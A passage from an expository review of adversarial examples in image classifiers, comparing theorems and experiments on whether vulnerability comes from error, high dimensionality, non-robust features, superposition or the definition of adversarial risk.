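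The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at their centre. A classifier could be right everywhere inside a large ball around the photograph and wrong everywhere outside it, with the ball just big enough to contain 99% of the noisy copies. In the 150,528-value example, the ball's radius is about 390s, so the clean photograph is very robust, while a typical noisy copy is only about 1.65s from an error. Showing that clean photographs have errors nearby therefore takes the measurements on networks as well as the theorem.

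### Random and adversarial changes compared

Sutton and colleagues also compared random and deliberate changes on three image collections besides CIFAR-10. The last three columns of the table below give the share of vulnerable images on which at least one random change caused an error, with the size of the random changes as a multiple of the successful attack's size. The first three rows are median test results for networks that separate two classes. The ImageNet rows are for standard networks with 1,000 classes.

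| Images | Accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

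Random changes twice the size of the adversarial ones almost never caused errors. Random changes ten times the size often did on the small images, but rarely on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values. This would be expected if harmful changes are harder to find by chance in higher dimensions.

However, the flat-boundary model predicts even fewer successes. On CIFAR-10, a random change of ten times the attack's size would have to move the image 5.5 standard deviations towards the boundary. With 2,000 attempts per image, that would happen for about 0.003% of images, but the measured figure is 40.6%. The attack may account for part of the difference, since the flat model would fit if the true nearest error were about 40% closer than the one the attack found. On ImageNet the required movement is 39 standard deviations, and no small correction can explain even the 2.5% measured there. The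 flat-boundary model is therefore reasonable for estimating how close errors are, but not how rare they are.

### Proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable

Other researchers tried to prove that every classifier must be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that holds at least half of the probability.

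Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assumed that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to a given class, and that the probability density of the class is never more than U times the uniform density. Nearly every image in the class is then either misclassified or within a short l2 distance of an image that the classifier labels differently. With U = 1 and an l2 distance of 2, fewer than one image in a million is an exception. That distance is small in a cube with 150,528 dimensions, whose diagonal is 388 long. For the l-infinity limits that most experiments use, the result usually gives no guarantee.

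In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth generator produces images from random vectors with d normally distributed entries. If a unit change in the vector changes the image by at most L, and no class has more than half of the images, then a change of length at most 2L can alter any classifier's answer on at least 83% of images. If images are scaled to the same average length as the vectors, about √d, this change is small compared with a typical image when d is large and L is moderate.

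Their theorem also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models, which the comparison with rational numbers could not explain. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither gives any one label to more than 45% of them, then for at least 73% of images a single change of length 2L alters both classifiers' answers.

These two results apply even to perfect classifiers because both proofs count any nearby change of answer as an adversarial example. If the true classes meet throughout the space, a short move may really turn a member of one class into a member of another, and a perfect classifier would be right to change its answer. The apparent conflict with the claim that error is the cause comes from this definition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018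 theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues that counts only changes that end in a real mistake. That theorem therefore requires a classifier with a nonzero error rate and a sufficiently concentrated data distribution. It is the closest of the three to the spheres result.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their argument also works in reverse, so if small changes do not fool human vision, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

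### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The weak point is the limit on density. If the images in a class use only half of the range of each pixel value, they fill a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is at least 2ⁿ. For images with 150,528 values, the distance needed for Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to guarantee anything then rises from about 2 to about 182, nearly half of the cube's diagonal. A change that large could replace the picture altogether. Shafahi and colleagues themselves name the data distribution, not the number of dimensions, as the primary cause of vulnerability.

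Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes occupy, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. For each class they fitted the smallest box that contained all the images and was aligned with the directions in which they vary. At 32 × 32 pixels, the average box for a seed class was equivalent in volume to one spanning 45% of the range in every dimension. At 96 × 96 pixels, this fell to about 5%. Even at 45%, the classes occupy too little of the cube for the theorem to be informative about any realistic attack.

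The boxes are probably too small, and more so at the higher resolutions. The team had only 300 photographs for each seed class and expanded each set to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering them, but altered copies vary less than new photographs would. Even so, the theorem fails by such a wide margin that a moderate correction would not make it hold.

They also cite a result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions increases. This condition does not guarantee robustness, since two very thin regions can still lie side by side. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Nobody has a practical way to check that for photographs, so the theory does not establish whether adversarial examples for them are avoidable.

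Because the theory was inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the question experimentally. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, combining four designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods of cleaning the input. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food photographs, and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated images.

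The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the mean squared change per pixel would have fallen 39-fold if the l2 distance to the nearest error had stayed the same. It fell by less than that, so the distance grew, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs and from 0.9 to 1.2 on the AI-generated pictures. The larger images are therefore more vulnerable if one measures the change per pixel, but less vulnerable if one measures it in total.

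The networks for larger images also tended to be more accurate on unaltered pictures, so fewer ordinary errors went with less robustness per pixel. This counts against the expectation that better accuracy will cure the problem. It is still compatible with the spheres result, in which a rise in dimension can outweigh a fall in error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

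A theorem about untrained networks suggests that design plays some part in vulnerability. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) considered convolutional networks with random weights that answer yes or no according to whether their output is positive. They proved that, for any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in size, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the answer with probability at least 95%. This happens because the output is typically moderate in size, and its slope is steep and steady enough over a short distance for one step to carry it past zero. For a typical input x with n values, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This is essentially the shortest possible, and improves on *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*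 (2025), which showed that adversarial examples exist but at a greater distance.

This proof makes no assumption about how images are distributed, so the objection about small regions does not apply to it. It assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth non-linear functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU. More importantly, it covers networks before training, and training could move the boundary away from the data. The proof shows that a convolutional network is fragile before the training data or the loss has affected it.

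### What remains of the disagreement

Adversarial errors are rare in the data, but this is the only one of the three readings of the needle-in-a-haystack image that fully fits the evidence. The spheres task even depends on this rarity, since its networks had errors that 20 million random points did not reveal. Errors are rare among changes to a single image only when the changes are about as small as the attacker's. When random changes are 20 or more times larger, 1% of them can produce errors. Errors are not rare among all possible inputs for these networks, much as with the linear classifier. When Ford and colleagues plotted slices through image space, they often found an attacker's error and a random noise error in the same connected region, with the attacker's error at the edge nearest the original image.

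Both views therefore accept that a network can have very low standard risk and very high adversarial risk. They disagree about whether reducing ordinary error is enough. A classifier with no errors anywhere within the adversary's reach has no adversarial examples, and on the spheres one network achieved this through ordinary training. But zero standard risk is a weaker condition, as the classifier g in the previous section showed, and a tiny positive error rate may be far from enough. On a sphere of radius 1 with 150,528 dimensions, an average distance of 0.1 to the nearest error would require an error rate below 1 in 10^300. No test set could distinguish that rate from one in a billion, and a developer judging by average loss would have almost no reason to lower the error rate from one to the other.

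## The view that accuracy and robustness conflict

Continuing to lower a network's ordinary error rate might make the network more vulnerable to adversarial attack. The needle-in-a-haystack view is compatible with this but doesn't predict it, and the view that vulnerability follows from error suggests the opposite. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where this must happen, and where the most accurate classifier fails almost completely against an adversary.

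### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers called features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1) = independent normal values with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

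An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1. But the adversary can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. That mean is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. Each change is much smaller than the feature's random variation, yet the weak features now have exactly the same distribution as those of the opposite class.

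The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, uses both kinds of evidence. It reports the sign of

2.9·x₁ + 600·(average of the weak features)

where 2.9 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and 600 is 2ηd. A typical average of 0.03 contributes 18, about six times as much as x₁, so the first feature matters only when the average is within 0.005 of zero. This classifier is right on about 99.95% of unaltered examples and at most about 0.6% of altered ones. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right on 95% of both.

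Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this trade-off. If the standard error is δ and the adversary can change each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% the two can be equal, as they are for x₁ alone. The proof compares what a classifier sees before and after the attack:

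1. In unaltered data, x₁ points to the wrong class on 5% of examples, while the weak features come from the distribution of the right class. Suppose the classifier sides with x₁ on a share q of these conflicts. That alone gives it an error rate of 0.05q, so q is at most 20δ.
2. The adversary shifts the weak features of every example to the distribution of the other class. They now conflict with x₁ on 95% of examples, and x₁ is the one that is right.
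3. These conflicts look the same as the ones in unaltered data, so the classifier still sides with x₁ on a share q of them. It gets at most 0.95 × 20δ = 19δ of all examples right this way.
4. On the other 5%, x₁ and the weak features both point to the wrong class. A classifier could gain here only by contradicting both, but that would cost it far more accuracy on unaltered data, where both usually point to the right class. The limit stays at 19δ.

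The proof does not depend on how the classifier is trained, so the limit would remain even if a developer had enough data to know the distribution perfectly. On the two spheres of the previous section, by contrast, a classifier with no errors is also robust. In the present task, a developer who wants robustness has to train for it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features have mean 0.04, a support vector machine trained for low average loss on the whole distribution has over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training it for low adversarial loss makes it ignore the weak features and reach 95% on both measures.

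The conflict comes from an assumption, which Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, that no classifier for this task is both robust and more than 99% accurate. People seem to be a counterexample for photographs, because they appear to classify them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks beat people on some benchmarks, potentially because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. This explanation is a conjecture about photographs, and the theorem is not evidence for or against it.

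Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found a trade-off in a simpler setting, where each class is normally distributed. If two classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust to l2-bounded perturbations, but if one is more common, no classifier minimises both standard and adversarial error, whatever the training method or amount of data.

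An example with a single measurement shows why. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in each class, with a mean of −1 for the common class, which makes up 90% of examples, and +1 for the rare class. An adversary can move it by 0.5. Without an attack, the most accurate boundary is at 1.10, nearer the rare class, because most examples in the middle belong to the common class. The adversary in effect moves the means to −0.5 and +0.5, and because the classes are then closer together, the boundary that minimises adversarial error is farther out, at 2.20. The first boundary has a standard error of 7.0% and an adversarial error of 12.2%. The second lowers adversarial error to 9.9% but raises standard error to 8.9%, and it mislabels 88% of the rare class even without an attack.

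### The accuracy that trained networks lose

Adversarially trained image networks do lose standard accuracy, and they lose more when they train against larger changes. Tsipras and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit, using the same limit in training and in the attack:

| Limit per pixel | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
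| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Training on equal numbers of altered and unaltered photographs recovered some of the lost standard accuracy. At a limit of 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by about two percentage points at a limit of 0.3 and did not reduce it at the smallest limits.

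The effect also depended on the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, mostly on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the altered images then serve as useful extra examples. As they added more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. This gap widened with more data over the range they tested, as their theory predicts, whereas one would expect it to narrow if the loss came only from a shortage of data. A far larger training set might still reverse the trend.

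These measurements can't show that the loss is unavoidable. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 87.3% standard accuracy at 8/255, nearly eight points more than this one, so the size of the loss depends on the network and its training as well as on the photographs. Some researchers attribute the loss to limited data or to allowed changes that alter the correct answer.

The CIFAR-10 figures also date from 2018, so we cannot infer from them how large the gap is for the best networks of 2025 and 2026. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) still treated the gap as real in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, where they listed reduced accuracy after adversarial training among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

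To check whether real images resemble their task, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the adversary's limit. The team also trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results fit the theory well, but the experiment covered only two digits and a linear classifier. Some of the weak correlations may also have arisen by chance in a finite training set, in which case more data would remove them.

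### Useful features that an adversary can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues extended the idea from a constructed task to photographs. They traced vulnerability to non-robust features, which help a network predict the label. For this reason, they objected to treating robustness as a goal that developers can pursue independently of accuracy.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, two quantities describe it:

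usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. In the worked task, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under attack. Ordinary training favours the weak features because it optimises only for usefulness without an attack. In his lecture, Mądry described this as "all correlation is good correlation".

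To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training photograph, and use projected gradient descent to alter the photograph until the network reports that class. The l2 limit is 0.5, or about 1% of the brightness range for a typical pixel value.
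3. Label the altered photograph with the wrong class. A picture that still plainly shows a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

When the team picked the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. If the adversarial changes had been meaningless noise, the new networks would have learned nothing that applied to correctly labelled photographs.

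In the random version, an alteration towards "cat" might contain faint traces of ears and whiskers, which are robust features, and the new network might learn from those. A second version made this less likely by always using the next class in the list as the wrong class, so every visible cat had the label "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would call test cats deer and get almost nothing right, but the new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

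On CIFAR-10 it gave only 16.2% of the test photographs the shifted label, the one that visible shapes would suggest. The result reversed when the team made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead. The new network gave 65.5% of photographs the shifted label and only 5.8% the correct one.

The experiment shows that non-robust features can support a fair amount of accuracy, but not that high accuracy requires them, since they might merely duplicate what robust features already provide. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution where this happens. On it, ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary training leads networks to use fragile patterns, but the case for a real conflict on photographs still rests on the accuracy that adversarially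 trained networks lose.

### A training set with the fragile features removed

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last layer before the output for each training photograph. They then started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and changed it until it produced the same values. The result got the first photograph's label. It should share with that photograph only the features that the robust network uses. Finally, they trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

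| Training of the tested network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

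The third row is a control. Rebuilding the images with an ordinary network's features did not produce robustness, so rebuilding alone cannot explain the result in the second row. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, did not lower robust accuracy much further.

Ordinary training can therefore produce a moderately robust network if the data are right, so neither gradient descent nor a standard network design makes fragility inevitable. But the robustified images came from a network that had already undergone adversarial training, so creating them still required a search for harmful changes. The network trained on them was also much less robust than the one they came from, with 21.85% accuracy under attack at the larger limit, compared with 70.90%.

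The features account also predicts how attacks transfer between networks. In the constructed task, lowering the weak features fools every classifier that relies on them. If real networks are similar, designs that readily learn the first network's non-robust features should also be easier to fool with its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the images with next-class labels, and those that scored higher on the original test set were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

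### The replies on Distill

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which brought together several replies to these experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined the loophole in the random version and found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The next-class result is harder to explain this way, because there the robust features point to the wrong answer.

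Other replies concerned the definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives examples of features that satisfy it. One type combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The combination is useful and fragile even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but say that networks trained on relabelled images would not generalise if the features they learned were of this type.

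Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on all the data. For example, the fragile classifier g from the needle-in-a-haystack argument agrees with the robust classifier f on all the data. The definition therefore does not distinguish a fragile pattern in the photographs from a defect in the function a network learned.

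Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design, which differed only in their random starting weights. His attack searched for a change that made the first network report the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one. This should avoid any pattern that networks generally learn from the data. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with next-class labels, once with ordinary attacks and once with his own:

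| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Relabelled training: correct labels on test photographs | Relabelled training: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

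His changes fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about correct labels. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and the choice of attack determines which kind a researcher finds. The original effect also depends on the set-up. In the first row, with ordinary l-infinity attacks, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the adversarial changes, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had measured with smaller l2 changes.

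Nakkiran's second example was a task with no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images, and it was robust after one pass through the data. Training continued until the network reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels, and stopping early would have prevented it without reducing accuracy.

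Ilyas and colleagues replied beneath Nakkiran's comment and in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. They wrote that they had never claimed useful features cause every adversarial example, only that some vulnerability would remain after developers fixed all the defects. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's changes stopped transferring to other models and stopped being useful for training at the same time, as their account of transfer predicts.

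According to a later philosophical article, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical commenters ended up replicating and extending the findings. That is fair for the relabelling result, but Nakkiran's examples refute the stronger reading of the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that adversarial examples are never bugs.

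### Features stored in overlapping directions

In 2025, Gorton and Lewis revived a different explanation, which attributes the conflict to how networks store features. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes to the next. A layer with 20 activations can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others, which is called interference. This rarely matters when each input activates only a few features.

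An adversary can make the interference add up through many small changes inside the network. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary input that fully activates five of them shifts the target by about 0.2, because the effects partly cancel. An adversary who changes each of the 1,000 by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the target, shifts it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present.

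Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when each feature occurred less often. Across 30 networks trained with different feature frequencies, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as robust ones. However, the robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation.

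Nobody can directly set or measure the level of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. They studied versions of ResNet18, an image network, that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. The error was smaller for more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last layer they examined, the average number of active features rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the one-step attack.

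The real-network results show that robust training changes how a network stores features, but they don't show that superposition made the network vulnerable in the first place. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied toy models and vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and found that the arrangement of features predicted which classes were most vulnerable and how well attacks would transfer. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also cautions that a formula for the best attack does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

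The superposition account and the non-robust features account are hard to tell apart with these experiments. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result by arguing that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can still learn. Conversely, if Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so it needs less superposition.

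The two accounts differ more clearly on whether a larger network could avoid the conflict. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the conflict is in the data, so no network can avoid it, whatever its size. If superposition is the cause, a network loses accuracy as it becomes more robust because it has too few dimensions to keep its features separate. Gorton and Lewis call that trade-off fundamental and unavoidable, but on their account a large enough network could store the same features with less overlap. Comparing the accuracy lost by networks of increasing size, with the data and the perturbation set held fixed, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

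## The view that the conflict comes from definitions and limited data

People recognise photographs accurately and ignore changes too small to see, so accuracy and robustness can apparently go together. Some researchers conclude that the two do not really conflict in natural tasks. They argue that networks lose accuracy in adversarial training because some definitions of adversarial risk penalise correct answers and because training sets are too small to teach a robust rule. On this view, a developer with a sound definition and enough data could train a network that is both accurate and robust.

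### Which label counts after the change

Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the true label is the number's sign. A classifier has learned a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0, so it misclassifies numbers between 0 and 0.01 as negative. Its standard error is 0.5%. An adversary may move each input by up to 0.1.

The adversarial error depends on what we compare the classifier's new answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, identified three choices in the literature, which give these results here:

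| The new answer is an error if it differs from | Learned threshold, 0.01 | True threshold, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| the true label of the original input | 10% | 10% |
| the classifier's answer to the original input | 10% | 10% |
| the true label of the altered input | 10.5% | 0% |

The usual formula for adversarial risk keeps the original label. If an adversary moves 0.05 to −0.05, only "positive" counts as correct, although −0.05 is negative. The true rule therefore has an adversarial error of 10%. If the label is instead updated to match the moved input, the true rule makes no errors. Under this definition, the learned rule fails on every input between −0.1 and 0.11, because the adversary can move any of these inputs into the strip that the rule gets wrong.

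With equally common classes, keeping the original label gives the true rule an adversarial error of 10%, but no other classifier does better. This changes if 90% of the inputs are negative, spread evenly from −1 to 0, and 10% are positive, spread evenly from 0 to 1. With original labels, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.1 then lowers the adversarial error from 10% to 2% but raises the standard error from 0% to 1%, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With true labels, there is no trade-off, because the same move also raises the adversarial error, from 0% to 11%.

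Diochnos and colleagues point out that all three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and no allowed change alters a true label. Otherwise they can differ widely. The team studied rules that answer "yes" only when every switch on a list is on. Suppose the true list has 10 switches, and a learned list has the same 10 plus 90 unnecessary ones. With the switches set at random, the learned rule is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. It looks very robust because changing its answer takes about 50 flips on average, but making it wrong takes only about five. Those flips turn on all 10 switches that matter, so the right answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

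Classifiers can be vulnerable even when altered inputs are judged by their true labels. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for random strings of 10,000 bits, an adversary who can flip about 117 bits can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. As with the spheres, only a classifier with no errors is immune.

### When the most accurate classifier is also robust

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a definition that counts a change as adversarial only if the classifier was right before it, the true label stays the same, and the classifier's answer becomes wrong. Under this definition, the learned rule in the first threshold example has an adversarial risk of 5% on top of its standard error, and the true rule has no adversarial risk.

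On one version of this view, the true label of any input is the answer a Bayes-optimal classifier gives. Such a classifier has no adversarial errors, because any change to an input that alters its answer also alters the true label. It also has the lowest possible standard error. Minimising any weighted sum of standard and adversarial risk therefore leads to a Bayes-optimal classifier, and there is no trade-off.

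The same conclusion holds with the original labels if the data satisfy a margin condition, which requires that, for almost every input, a Bayes-optimal classifier gives the same answer wherever the adversary can move that input. Suggala and colleagues tested this on points in two squares separated by a gap of 2, with 30% of the labels in each square wrong. The standard error of adversarially trained linear classifiers stayed at the unavoidable 30% while the adversary could move a point by at most 1 in each coordinate, but could rise when the adversary could move points further.

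This argument largely depends on treating the Bayes-optimal classifier as the source of true labels. Suggala and colleagues justify this by saying that people label the images and are also the standard for robustness. If people are not Bayes-optimal, there is again a trade-off, as they acknowledge, because the most accurate classifier is then not the one that best agrees with people under attack. This could happen with photographs, where Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may predict labels from faint patterns that people ignore. Reversing those patterns would change the Bayes-optimal label, but a person would still see the same object.

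Suggala and colleagues' definition also fits some security problems poorly. A malicious PDF stays malicious when an attacker adds keywords typical of harmless files, but a Bayes-optimal detector that uses only keyword counts might then classify it as harmless. Under the definition, this would not be an adversarial error, even though the user would still open a malicious file.

Even where the best classifier is robust, ordinary training may not find it. Suppose thousands of coordinates are zero throughout the data, and a linear classifier starts with a small random weight on each. These weights never affect the training loss, so gradient descent never changes them, and an adversary can reverse the classifier's answer by slightly changing all the unused coordinates. Suggala and colleagues proved that, on data of this kind, gradient descent can produce a classifier with the lowest possible standard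 error but an adversarial risk of at least 95%. They conclude that developers still need adversarial training. On this point they agree with Mądry and Kolter that low standard risk does not guarantee robustness.

Their experiments also bear on whether larger networks reduce the conflict. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small perturbations, more complex adversarially trained networks had lower standard error. We would expect this if standard and adversarial training approach the same best classifier. However, ordinary networks often improve with size too, so the result does not show that the gap between the two kinds of network would close.

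### Errors on and off the data manifold

Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one realistic image into another, for example by tilting a letter, while moving off it produces an image that the data distribution would never generate.

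In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They then attacked trained classifiers in two ways. The first was an ordinary attack that changed the pixels by up to 0.3. The second changed the drawing program's settings, so the result was always a realistic letter with the same correct label.

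The ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it. The realistic image closest to an adversarial one was nearly always the original. Attacks along the manifold were harder to find and made recognisable changes. On handwritten characters, where the team had to approximate the manifold with a trained image generator, one attack removed the tail of an 8.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks on normally trained networks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that robustness to attacks along the manifold is essentially ordinary generalisation, while robustness to attacks that leave the manifold is largely independent of generalisation.

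The claim about errors on the manifold is too strong as a general rule. In the two-spheres experiment, the attack also stayed on the manifold, yet it found errors in networks that had made none in testing. Test error and adversarial error on the manifold fell together in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, but a network with low test error can still have adversarial examples on the manifold.

They found that better generalisation made networks neither less nor more robust to ordinary attacks. This is evidence against a conflict, but it equally supports the view that robustness is a separate goal. The team attribute the accuracy lost in adversarial training to the harder task of learning to resist unrealistic patterns as well as recognise letters. On the synthetic letters, an adversarially trained network matched the accuracy of an ordinary one with about 1.5 to 2 times as much training data.

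### Agreement with infinite data, conflict on a finite sample

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a problem where the two goals are fully compatible given infinite data, yet adversarial training on a small sample reduces accuracy. The task is to predict a number y from a number x. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The correct prediction is the nearest whole number, but the y values in the training data include random noise. An adversary may move an input between a whole number and the two points at distance ε from it.

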